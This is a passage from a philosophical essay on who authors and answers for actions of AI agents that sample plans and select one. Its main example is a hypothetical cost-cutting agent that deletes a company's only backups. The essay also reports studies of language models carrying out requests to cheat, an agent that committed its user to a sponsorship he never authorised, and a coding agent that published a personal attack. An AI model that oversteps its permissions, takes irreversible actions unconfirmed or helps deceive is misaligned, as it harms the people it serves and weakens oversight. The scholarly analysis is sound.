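Dennett and Doyle could accept that last claim, since they credit the person with the selection, not the chance. So Keshet's remarks on selection matter more for a sample-and-select agent. He observes that systems that produce several candidate answers and keep one typically select by likelihood, by agreement among the candidates or by an external score. A model that writes several explanations and keeps the most frequent one has not understood them as competing reasons.

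This view seems right when the scoring rule is a formula. Ranking options by savings leaves out the lost backups, so the agent never weighs that loss.

### Keshet's replies to his critics

In an appendix, Keshet answers an objection based on Dennett's intentional stance, that a system is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires works well. Keshet replies that this success shows how people model the system, not that its states mean anything to the system itself. The reply works against anyone who thinks useful prediction is all there is to having beliefs. It works less well against List, who treats successful explanation as evidence of real agency. Keshet can offer List a simpler explanation when the selector is a savings formula, but "statistical patterns" is not a usable explanation when the selector is a language model.

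Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a silicon system could have beliefs just as a brain does. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists care about what happens between input and output, as McCarthy did when he denied free will to programs that look up their moves in a table. Keshet adds that no functional organization is enough without intrinsic meaning and authorship, but this is roughly the claim functionalists reject.

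He has more in common with compatibilists, who think free will can coexist with determinism if the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but argues that language models fail the test, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they cannot regard their actions as their own.

### Whether people have intrinsic intentionality

Dennett describes a vending machine built to detect American quarters. If someone ships it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, and people there use it to detect that coin, the same internal state comes to count as detecting the Panamanian coin. Nothing inside the machine determines which coin the state is about. Few philosophers would dispute this account of vending machines, but Dennett thinks it is also true of people, with natural selection in place of the engineers. If he is right, human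 intentionality is derived too, and step 2 would disqualify everyone.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett's discussion fails to establish this for the contents of thoughts. That failure would not prove that thoughts have non-derived content. Searle, on whose definitions Keshet mostly relies, took it as a starting point that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. Keshet takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality is, and allows that it may be entirely physical, so it is hard to know how anyone would check for it in a machine or in another person.

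The one sign Keshet offers is contact with the world. He borrows from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols could mean anything to a system that only relates them to other symbols. Keshet thinks that models trained on text are in this position, and that models with cameras or microphones are not much better off, because their text processing tends to dominate their visual and audio input. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a newer form of the problem for systems that compute with lists of numbers, and separates reference to things in the world from relations among a system's own representations.

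An agent has more contact with the world than a chatbot. Hydari and Iqbal explain that what an agent reads after each step depends on its last action and on the current state of databases, files and clocks. If the cloud-bill agent deletes a storage volume, the next list of volumes it reads is shorter. Keshet could reply that the list reaches the agent as more text, but people also learn much of what they know about their cloud storage from text.

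Philosophers disagree about whether a model's words mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that meaning often depends on a speaker's intention to refer or communicate, though speakers may be unable to put that intention into words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a contrary argument by Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory that words are about things when they do their job through a mapping onto the world. The paper adds that even if Grindrod is right, it would not follow that the model has a mind. The storage service deletes whatever volume the command names, whether or not the command meant anything to the generator.

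Intrinsic intentionality therefore supports Keshet's conclusion only weakly. The requirement that an agent can own or disown its actions is more promising, because whether an agent meets it affects how the agent behaves.

### An agent that rejects its own plans

Keshet claims only that systems *typically* select by likelihood, agreement or an external score. Suppose the designer of the cloud-bill agent has the generator write an assessment of the winning plan before the agent carries it out. If the generator rejects the plan, the agent draws sixteen new candidates. The generator writes that the backups in plan C are the only copies of the customer records, and rejects the plan. The point about external scores no longer applies, because the model that proposed the plan also rejected it, for a reason a competent engineer would accept.

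Keshet would presumably answer as he does for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The same token-by-token process produces those steps and the rest of the text, so he counts the steps as statistical selection and not deliberation. But a system that produces text statistically can also be responsive to reasons, in the sense that its decisions change with the facts. Someone could test this by telling the generator in half the trials that a second copy of the backups exists. If it approved the deletion in those trials and rejected it in the rest, it would be responding to at least one reason.

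The demand for commitment is harder to meet because the review is itself a random draw. If the generator rejects plan C nine times out of ten and always approves A and B, the agent deletes the backups in 1.7 percent of runs instead of 14.9 percent. This makes the agent much safer, but it still reaches different verdicts on plan C from the same facts. Keshet similarly criticizes models that assert in one context that people ought to keep promises, justify breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. People are also inconsistent, but a person who hears both of her statements read back can usually give one up or explain the difference.

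An agent that recorded its verdicts, compared new ones with old ones and corrected any conflicts would partly meet this demand. Keshet could still object that none of this means anything to the system, but that repeats his claim about intrinsic intentionality. His argument is strong against best-of-n with a fixed formula, but much weaker against agents that check and correct their verdicts in this way.

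### What the designer and the operator each contribute

Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. His five steps concern only the system, so they don't establish this conclusion, and he doesn't divide the responsibility among these parties. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers the owner, the user who triggered the action, the deploying organisation and the developers who gave the agent unrestricted command-line access, but leaves open who is responsible.

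The designer of the cloud-bill agent chose a generator that proposes deletion once in a hundred draws, and wrote a rule that ranks plans by savings. The operator chose the goal, the number of draws and the access permissions. The draw has no standards, so any standard the deletion expresses came from a person. A manager who tells her assistant to cancel the contract of whichever supplier charges the most has made that decision, even if she doesn't know which supplier it will be. One can argue that people who set an agent to do whatever saves the most have likewise decided on the deletion.

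The comparison is imperfect because the manager knows the result will be a cancelled contract, whereas the operator doesn't know what kind of plan will be selected. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) uses Frankfurt's idea of identifying with a motive to ask whether people can fully own an action when an assistant supplied the plan or carried it out for them. The operator identified with saving money but never saw plan C, and might have been appalled by it. It is therefore easier to say that people authored the standard and the procedure than that they authored the particular deletion.

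How much the designer and the operator each contributed to the deletion is partly a matter of arithmetic. The chance of deletion under two rules and two settings of n is:

| Designer's rule | 1 draw | 16 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks deletion first | 1% | 14.9% |
| Ranks deletion last | 1% | 1 in 10^32 |

An operator who raises n from 1 to 16 under the savings rule makes the agent about fifteen times more likely to delete backups, without changing the rule or the model. Under the other rule, the same change makes deletion practically impossible. With a single draw, the designer's rule makes no difference because there is nothing to rank. The operator's contribution therefore can't be measured without reference to the designer's, or the designer's without reference to the operator's.

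The same is true of the runs with 16 draws that end in deletion. In about 7 percent of them the first draw was already plan C, so the agent would have deleted the backups even with n set to 1. In the other 93 percent, the deletion depended on the operator's extra draws. But in practically all of the runs it also depended on the designer's ranking, since the agent would have carried out another plan if deletion had been ranked last. The two percentages add up to nearly 200 percent, so they cannot divide a fixed amount of blame between the operator and the designer.

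Raising n always favours the plan that the rule ranks first, whereas picking a new seed blindly leaves every plan's chances unchanged. An operator who raises n is in effect asking for more of whatever the rule rewards, which is closer to endorsing the rule than to leaving the choice to chance. This is one reply to the objection that n is only a number, like the seed, and that nobody becomes an author by typing in a seed.

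Operators usually have a good reason for sampling many times. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the more often a system samples a hard question, the more likely a correct answer is to appear among the tries. The system still has to return one answer, however, so having a correct one among the tries is not enough. More sampling also makes harmful plans more likely to appear.

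The operator may also not know that plan C is possible. Fifty trial runs with a single draw each have a 60 percent chance of producing no deletion. If the operator then sets n to 16, the next fifty runs will almost certainly include a deletion. The designer can find out more easily, because 299 single draws from the generator have a 95 percent chance of producing plan C at least once. However, the operator is more likely to know that these backups are the only copies.

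*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) offers a stricter way of separating the two. It defines a person as responsible for an outcome if some action open to them would have been guaranteed to prevent it, whatever anyone else did. In its example, a driver brakes at a yellow light and collides with a lorry. The lorry driver could have done nothing that was guaranteed to avoid the collision, so the lorry driver is not responsible in this sense.

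The operator of the cloud-bill agent could have guaranteed that the backups survived by denying the agent permission to delete them. Setting n to 1 would still have left a 1 percent risk. The designer could not have guaranteed their survival by ranking deletion last, because a ranking has no effect when the operator draws only one plan. But the designer could have guaranteed it with a rule that refuses any plan to delete the backups, even when there is no other candidate. If both measures were available, the designer and the operator are both responsible by this test. However, the test ignores the increase in risk from 1 percent to 14.9 percent, which is all the operator contributed by raising n.

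### What people do when they can leave the means to a machine

So far, the operator has innocently wanted a lower bill and never thought of the backups. A less innocent operator might like a broad goal because it doesn't specify the means. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 experiments, across four main studies, that tested whether people use machines this way.

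In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen. They earned 1 cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by overstating the rolls. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by writing a rule for each face of the die, by choosing one of three sets of training examples, or by setting a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those with the option used it. The results were very similar:

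| How the participant reported | Participants, study 1 | Participants, study 2 | Honest, both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Program with chosen training examples | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Program with a goal dial | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

(The figures for delegation in study 2 cover only the people who chose to delegate.)

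The honesty rate in the last row is close to chance. Only one of the seven notches, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest, so someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. However, Köbis and colleagues report that their main findings also held when they analysed the reported die rolls themselves, so the way they sorted people into honest and dishonest doesn't explain the whole effect.

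In their third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model, and 975 others acted as the human agents. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than people. The fourth study repeated the design with a task in which people could under-report income to avoid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, while the language models carried out about 95 percent with the die rolls and 60 percent with the tax. The four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced compliance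 with requests to cheat the most.

These results give some support to the view that people are the authors. A human agent who refuses applies her own standards, whereas the models mostly did what the person instructing them wanted. The dial also shows that a vague instruction is poor evidence of innocent wishes. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid the moral discomfort of cheating when they needn't spell it out. This is plausible, but the methods of giving instructions differed in other ways, and the participants' answers about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern. In a supplementary study, which is closer to the case of an operator picking a generator by its record, people who chose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*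 reports the opposite effect in a game where group members contribute to avoid a shared loss.

None of the programs in the first two studies drew several complete plans and scored them, though the one behind the dial did use chance. The real rolls added up to 35, and the participant used the dial to set a target between 35 and 60. The program then picked rolls at random and adjusted them until the total matched. The participant therefore decided how much to cheat, and chance affected only which rolls were falsified. At a target of 60, chance had no effect on the result because every roll had to be a six.

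A bigger difference is that lying was the only way to earn more from the die rolls, so "maximize profit" was in effect a request to lie. Telling the cloud-bill agent to cut the bill is not a request to delete the backups, because it can also cut the bill by resizing idle machines. The experiments would be more relevant to an operator who had already seen the agent try to delete backups and then raised n without changing the rule or the permissions.

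## The views that no one is the author, or that several are together

An operator who has never seen the agent propose plan C can fairly say that deleting the backups was not their decision, and so can the designer, who may never have heard of this company's backups. If the savings rule is also too crude to make the system an author, the deletion seems to have no author. People set the standard for selecting a plan, and the generator happened to produce this plan on this run, so nobody's reasons covered deleting these backups.

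An action with no author doesn't have to leave a responsibility gap, a harm that someone should answer for even though nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. For example, a company may owe its customers compensation for a deletion that nobody authored. The philosophers who made the gap famous make the stronger claim that, with some machines, nobody can justly answer for the harm.

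### Matthias and the loss of control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To control something, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator by stating what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

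Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules while they run. One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust, and he thinks operators of learning machines lose control in the same way. He also argues that society can't simply give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.

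A sample-and-select agent does not change its own scoring rule. Matthias treats written rules as the easy case because anyone can inspect and correct them, and the savings formula is a written rule one line long. The generator is a harder case because it is a neural network, and Matthias points out that people can find out what such a network has learned only by testing it.

The example in his paper most like the agent is the genetic algorithm, which also produces candidates at random and keeps those that do well. To get through a maze, it generates random strings of left and right turns, discards those that keep hitting walls and recombines the rest. The designer doesn't know which string will succeed, but decided that every string would consist of left and right turns. The operator's permissions similarly fix which commands the cloud-bill agent's plans can carry out. However, it is much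 harder to foresee what a plan might do from a list of permitted commands than to foresee a route from "left" and "right".

So people control the rule and can know the range of commands, but they can't know which plan the generator will draw. At best they know the odds. Matthias argues in a footnote that knowing the odds doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly, that figure doesn't guarantee against errors.

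This seems too demanding. Someone who loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at another person can't know whether the gun will go off. The chance is 16.7 percent, and nobody would accept that uncertainty as an excuse. An operator who knows that 16 draws give a 14.9 percent chance of deletion, and runs the agent anyway, takes nearly the same risk with the backups. An operator who doesn't know the odds has a better excuse, but could learn them from enough test runs. Matthias could reply that society needs its lifts and accepts their errors, whereas nobody needs the revolver. That reply works for lifts, but the cloud-bill agent can resize machines and move data without permission to delete backups.

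### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Matthias attributes a learning machine's errors to the machine, but he doesn't examine whether anyone could blame it. Sparrow takes up that question in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by an artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine makes no mistake about the facts and has a reason for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who could be charged when a machine does it.

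The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make decisions they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, but the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.

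The machine is the only remaining candidate, but Sparrow argues that we can blame only something we could punish, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would feel we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible. Since he thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

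The argument depends on a strong notion of autonomy, which a sample-and-select agent with a fixed rule doesn't satisfy. Sparrow writes that "mere randomness provides no support for a claim to autonomy". A fully autonomous agent acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen, whereas the cloud-bill agent's only end came from people. Sparrow allows that a merely unpredictable weapon may be like long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire remains responsible for shells that land off target. By his reasoning, the operator who starts the agent can be responsible for plan C.

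The comparison with artillery slightly overstates what the operator knows. The officer knows what kind of harm to expect from a stray shell, because it does what an accurate one does, only in the wrong place. But a stray plan can be a different kind of act from the intended one. The comparison therefore works best for an operator who has looked at the kinds of plans the generator tends to produce.

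### Replies to the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides the responses into those of sceptics, who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept the gaps without much concern, and people who think the gaps should worry us. Daniel Tigard, a sceptic, denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates a gap. He distinguishes between attributing an act to someone, asking that person for reasons, and holding them to account. Johannes Himmelreich, another sceptic, rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm.

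How well these replies work depends on the scoring rule. With the savings formula, the designer can state exactly why plan C beat plan A, and can defend or regret having written a formula that ignores lost data. Suppose the designer replaces the formula with a model trained on which plans the company's managers approved. If nobody retrains this model, it still gives the same plan the same score, so testers can measure how often the agent selects deletion. But the designer can no longer explain why deletion ranks first, except by pointing to thousands of old approvals. If the model also keeps learning from each new approval, last month's measurements may be out of date, and the agent becomes a lot like Matthias's lift.

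This change weakens an appeal to control less than an appeal to reasons, because withholding permission to delete backups prevents the deletion whatever option a learned rule selects. The operator only needs to understand the danger well enough to withhold the permission. For harms that nobody thought to block, the critics can point to the decision to deploy a rule that keeps learning. Matthias himself grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings. But this makes someone answerable for taking a risk, and if the risk was reasonable, it is unclear that anyone is to blame for the resulting harm.

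Other critics, including Kiener (2025), argue that the problem is an abundance of responsibility rather than a lack of it, because AI makes many agents responsible for the same harm. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by distributing responsibility across the military chain of command. Others have the opposite worry, that each party's share becomes too small to matter. Luciano Floridi calls this "responsibility evaporation", according to Giessler's (2026) seminar slides, *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*.

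People who fear that responsibility will evaporate treat it as a fixed amount to be divided. This is wrong for the cloud-bill agent, because most of its deletions depend on both the designer's ranking and the operator's extra draws, so naming the designer doesn't make the operator less responsible. The fear is more realistic with a learned rule. A manager who approved a storage clean-up two years ago helped slightly to train the rule, but blaming her for the lost backups would be silly. If the rule came from thousands of such approvals, most contributors may be like her.

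Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the word "gap" covers four different problems. Matthias described a culpability gap, where nobody can legitimately be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to one another what they did and why. A public accountability gap is the same failure in an institution that owes citizens an explanation. In an active responsibility gap, people fail to see or take up their duty to prevent harm.

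These gaps can occur separately in the cloud-bill case. With a learned rule, an operator who ignored alarming test results is culpable even if no one can explain the ranking. With the savings formula, the ranking is easy to explain, but there can still be an active responsibility gap. The designer may assume that operators will withhold dangerous permissions, while the operator assumes that the designer has excluded dangerous plans. Each assumption is reasonable enough on its own, but together they mean that no one protects the backups.

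Some philosophers would leave certain responsibility gaps open. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous systems have to create a gap, and adds that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, where he welcomes some of them. As his title suggests, he has in mind choices where every option involves a serious moral loss, and where handing the choice to a machine may spare people something. The choice between resizing idle machines and deleting the backups wasn't tragic, so his argument does little to excuse the operator.

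Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace part of this dispute to older disagreements about responsibility that have little to do with machines, especially about how much weight to give attitudes such as resentment. Matthias mentions two conceptions of responsibility at the start of his paper. On one, a responsible person can explain her intentions and beliefs, and on the other she is a fit target for resentment or praise. The designer of the savings rule can easily explain her intentions, but it may seem unfair to resent her for the lost backups. Someone who ties responsibility to resentment will see a gap in this case, while someone who asks only for an explanation may not.

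### Yao's three types of interaction

If no single party authored the deletion, perhaps several did so together. In Michael Bratman's theory of shared activity, each participant intends that they do the thing together and plans with the other's part in mind. They adjust to each other as they go and remain committed to the activity, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses this theory to assign liability when an agent does harm. Yao claims only that AI systems behave as if they met Bratman's conditions, for instance by responding to feedback and breaking a goal into steps, and that users may relax their oversight as though they had a competent partner. Yao looks for the point where the agent departed from the plan the person had authorised. The framework has three types of interaction, one of which covers two cases, and borrows an analogy for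 each from American tort law.

| Interaction | Who plans | Legal analogy | Where liability tends to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | Defective products and missing warnings | The maker, if the tool or its warnings are defective |
| Collaborative planning, with the person setting the goal | The agent chooses the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
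| Collaborative planning, with the agent giving advice | The person decides whether to follow it | A professional relying on a consultant | The person, if they skipped the checks; the developer, if the system hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for private business | The developer, without proof of negligence |

Yao takes one case from a March 2026 newspaper report. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao counts this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was a means to the goal the man had set, even though the man had never authorised it.

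Yao would have a court classify a harmful step by using the log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible, without confirmation? In the cloud-bill case, the operator set the goal, deleting backups does lower the storage bill, the permissions allowed the deletion, and nobody confirmed it. The deletion therefore counts as collaborative planning with a missing confirmation.

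This classification helps an ordinary user more than it helps the operator. The man in the Davos case gave the agent a goal, and others presumably built its ability to negotiate and make commitments. The cloud-bill operator both set the goal and built the agent's abilities, so any liability that moves from the user to the deployer stays with the operator.

The contractor analogy also has a weakness. If a roofer injures a passer-by, the homeowner usually isn't liable, but the roofer can be. An AI agent can't pay damages, so Yao passes the liability to the developer or deployer, comparing the developer to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools. This may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from Bratman's account of planning. Yao is filling a gap that Matthias would recognise, where the contractor would normally be liable.

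A fixed rule makes autonomous drift less likely, because the cloud-bill agent can't replace saving money with some other aim when it selects a plan. But the rule scores each plan as a whole, and only by its savings. If a plan resizes the idle machines and also publishes an insulting article about the storage provider, the article doesn't reduce the savings, so the rule may still select that plan.

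An agent can do something like this without scoring rival plans. Yao describes a coding agent that, according to a software maintainer, published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The operator had reportedly let it find bugs, respond to other developers and blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao classifies each step of such an incident separately, so the original delegation counts as collaboration, while writing the attack moves towards drift. The same method would classify the insulting article separately from the resized machines, although the rule selected both at once.

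Bratman's conditions also bear on whether the designer and the operator acted together. If they work in one team and chose the rule and n together, they may well share a plan. If the designer sells the rule to hundreds of customers, the designer and the operator probably don't adjust to each other or have common knowledge of what the agent will do. Both then contributed to the deletion, but it was not their joint action, just as a car crash is not the joint action of the driver and the manufacturer. The designer authored a rule, the operator authored a goal and a set of limits, and both may be accountable for the result.

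### Whether the contributions can be separated

Dividing the contributions like this may not always be possible. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that human and machine contributions can become so entangled that nobody can work out afterwards who supplied what. They attribute this to chance in the agent's steps, changes in its independence across contexts, and the way user and agent respond to each other over time. In their example, a graphic-design agent picks up a client's style while the client picks up the agent's, and eventually there may be no answer to whose idea a particular motif was.

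Mukherjee and Chang mainly discuss copyright and patents, where an author or inventor is someone who contributed the creative elements, but they extend the argument to harm. If a hiring agent begins to discriminate after adapting to its surroundings, a court may be unable to tell whether the training data, the company's settings or the agent's own adaptation caused it. They propose that the law stop trying to separate entangled contributions and judge the outcome instead, for example by making developers of some high-risk agents liable without proof of fault.

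We can test this claim with a detailed log from the cloud-bill agent. Suppose the log lists all sixteen candidates with their scores, and shows that plan C came up once, on the eleventh draw, and ranked first. The generator proposed the deletion and the rule selected it. Without the eleventh draw, the agent would have carried out the second-ranked plan. Randomness alone therefore doesn't entangle the contributions, because the log records the result of each draw. This case isn't a counterexample to Mukherjee and Chang's view, since they accept that clear logs can make contributions separable.

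However, the log separates the parts of the machine, not the people behind them. Suppose the generator reads the operator's past feedback, and the operator has spent a year praising bold ways to save money. This has raised Plan C's probability on each draw from 1 to 5 percent, so with 16 draws the agent now deletes the backups in 56 percent of runs. The log of a single run might still look the same as before. To measure the operator's influence, someone would have to rerun the generator without the feedback and compare the results, which is possible if the company kept a copy.

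Separating the contributions becomes much harder if the operator's taste for bold savings came from reading the agent's plans, because nobody can rerun the operator's year without the agent. If the scoring rule also learns from the operator's approvals, the same history has shaped both the proposing and the selecting, and we can no longer tell what came from the designer and what from the operator by using a log that assigns each step to a part of the system. Mukherjee and Chang's claim is therefore plausible for long relationships between people and agents that learn from them, but weak for an agent with a frozen generator and a written rule, even though its plans are random.

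### Collaboration and the nearest human

Even if the contributions were thoroughly mixed, the agent would not be a co-author. Mukherjee and Chang report an objection by Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson, who hold that collaboration requires shared intentions, moral agency and influence over the objectives, and that AI has none of these. Mukherjee and Chang answer that an agent asked for a climate report might shift its focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adaptation, and so help decide the report's purpose. The cloud-bill agent can't change its purpose in this way, because its rule is fixed.

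Sven Nyholm has a more modest idea of collaboration. He thinks that machines such as self-driving cars and military robots exercise a kind of agency, but within collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage. The machine can be a junior partner without sharing anyone's intentions, and the people in charge remain responsible. This describes the cloud-bill agent quite well as long as somebody is in charge. An operator who sets n to 100, starts the agent on Friday evening and comes back on Monday has initiated the work but hardly supervised it.

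People may also pick the wrong person as the one in charge. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a passenger who gets blamed for a self-driving car's crash despite having no control over its driving.

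Suppose the company has a night-shift technician approve each winning plan. Her screen shows "Reorganise storage", a large saving and a button. She clicks the button, and the plan deletes the backups. She is easy to blame because her name is on the approval, but she never saw the other fifteen candidates, the scoring rule or the word "backups". Yao proposes requiring confirmation before irreversible steps, which could produce this situation, and acknowledges that users may grow used to such requests. The technician's approval makes her responsible for the deletion only if the screen shows her that the plan deletes the backups and she is free to refuse it.

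## Whether chance in the options weakens authorship

Even a technician who could read every plan in full would see the deletion only on some nights. With 16 draws, the agent selects plan C, which deletes the backups, in about 15 out of 100 runs. On the other nights, she would be approving cheaper storage or smaller machines. The operator's goal and the designer's rule are the same every night, so the deletion can seem to be due to luck. The best-known version of this worry is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's replay argument, which is about human free will.

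### The replay argument

In van Inwagen's example, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. He asks us to imagine God returning the universe to its exact state shortly before her decision and letting events run again, many times over. His reasoning, in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), goes roughly like this:

1. If nothing determines what Alice does, she tells the truth in some replays and lies in others.
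2. As the replays add up, the share in which she tells the truth settles near some figure, which we can treat as a probability.
3. Nothing sets the original occasion apart from the replays, so it was a matter of chance that she told the truth then.
4. If it is a matter of chance which of two things someone does, it is not up to her which she does.
5. So it was not up to Alice whether she told the truth.

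Van Inwagen still thinks that we have free will. He calls it a mystery because he thinks that determinism would rule it out too.

Suppose the cloud-bill agent gets its random numbers from a physical source, so its starting state does not determine them. In 1,000 replays from the moment the operator hands over the goal, the agent deletes the backups about 149 times, moves data to cheaper storage about 666 times and resizes machines about 185 times. Steps 1 to 3 then apply to the agent as they do to Alice, and it follows by step 4 that the deletion was not up to the agent.

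Now suppose each replay starts slightly later, after the sixteen candidates are listed but before the rule scores them. If plan C is among them, the agent deletes the backups in all 1,000 replays. Chance determined whether deletion got onto the list but did not affect the choice from it. The agent also did not choose deletion for lack of alternatives. In practically every run that ends in deletion, resizing machines was also on the list, and in about three-quarters of those runs all three plans were.

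In Alice's case, as van Inwagen describes it, the chance is in the decision itself, so there is no such later starting point. With the same reasons, she might have done either thing, and nothing explains why she did one rather than the other. By contrast, deletion's higher predicted savings explain why the agent chose it.

Counted from the moment the operator set the goal, it is still a matter of chance whether the backups survive, so one could object that starting the replay later only hides the luck. But that chance does not justify the conclusion in step 4. Imagine a customs officer who will let a smuggler through whenever one offers her money. Smugglers make the offer on about 15 days in 100, and she has no influence over which days. Whether she takes a bribe on a particular Tuesday is a matter of luck, but taking it is still her doing, because she would accept one on any day it was offered.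 Step 4 is plausible when chance comes between a person's standards and what she does, but much less plausible when chance only determines which options she applies those standards to.

The officer's willingness to take money is clearly her own, but it is less clear that the savings rule is the agent's own. That doubt would remain even if the agent used no randomness. But the agent is more closely connected to its options than the officer is to hers, because its own generator produced them, while her offers come from strangers.

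### Chance early in deliberation

Alfred Mele has discussed a view of human deliberation, much like Dennett's model, in which chance affects only which of a person's beliefs come to mind before she decides. He argues that this need not reduce her control, because even in a deterministic world people don't control everything that occurs to them. He offers the view as one that libertarians could take, without committing himself to it.

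The same is true of a scoring rule. If the designer replaced the random draws with a fixed list of plans, the agent would be more predictable, but the rule would still rank options it had no part in producing. The operator does lose some control to chance, because nobody can read a random list until the agent has drawn it. If the list were fixed, the operator could read it once and strike out plan C.

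Robert Kane, a libertarian, objects that chance early in deliberation never gives a person both open alternatives and control over which one she takes. She doesn't control which thoughts occur to her by chance, and once they occur, her existing beliefs and desires determine what she does with them. Kane wants some of the indeterminism to be in the choice itself, at least in what he calls self-forming actions, in which someone is torn between two courses and has good reasons for each. Whichever she takes, she acts on her own reasons, and the decision helps shape the person she becomes.

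The closest a sample-and-select agent comes to this is a random tie-break between two plans with equal scores, such as the one in the recovery planner of Hammar and colleagues. Replays from the finished list would then turn out differently, and van Inwagen's argument would apply again. Kane can answer that the agent's standards support either result, which works well if the tie is between two ways of resizing machines. If the tie were between resizing machines and deleting the backups, we would naturally object more to the rule that scored them equally than to the tie-break. Even with a random tie-break, the decision would not form the agent in Kane's sense, because the choice leaves the fixed rule unchanged.

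### Chance after the choice

In Eric Sanchis's proposed model of free will for artificial agents, the agent first makes a predictable choice, which a random switch may then replace with one made at random.

Suppose the designer gives the cloud-bill agent the careful rule that ranks deletion last, but adds a switch of this kind that, on one run in ten, discards the winning plan and carries out one of the sixteen candidates at random. The switch raises the chance that the agent deletes the backups from 1 in 10^32 to 1 in 1,000, because a candidate picked at random is plan C one time in a hundred. No ranking could bring the risk below that unless the generator or the switch also changed.

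If the rule ranks deletion first, the same switch slightly lowers the risk, from 14.9 to 13.5 percent. So chance after the selection doesn't always do more damage than chance in the options. A scoring rule can reject a bad plan that chance has put among the options, but the agent has no way to reject one that chance substitutes after the rule has selected.

The replay argument is therefore much stronger against Sanchis's model. Replays from the finished and scored list have different outcomes, and in some the agent carries out the plan its own rule ranked last. An engineer asked why could only answer that the switch had operated. The unpredictable second choice, which Sanchis treats as the source of the agent's free will, weakens the connection between the action and anyone's standards, including the agent's.

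### Projective simulation

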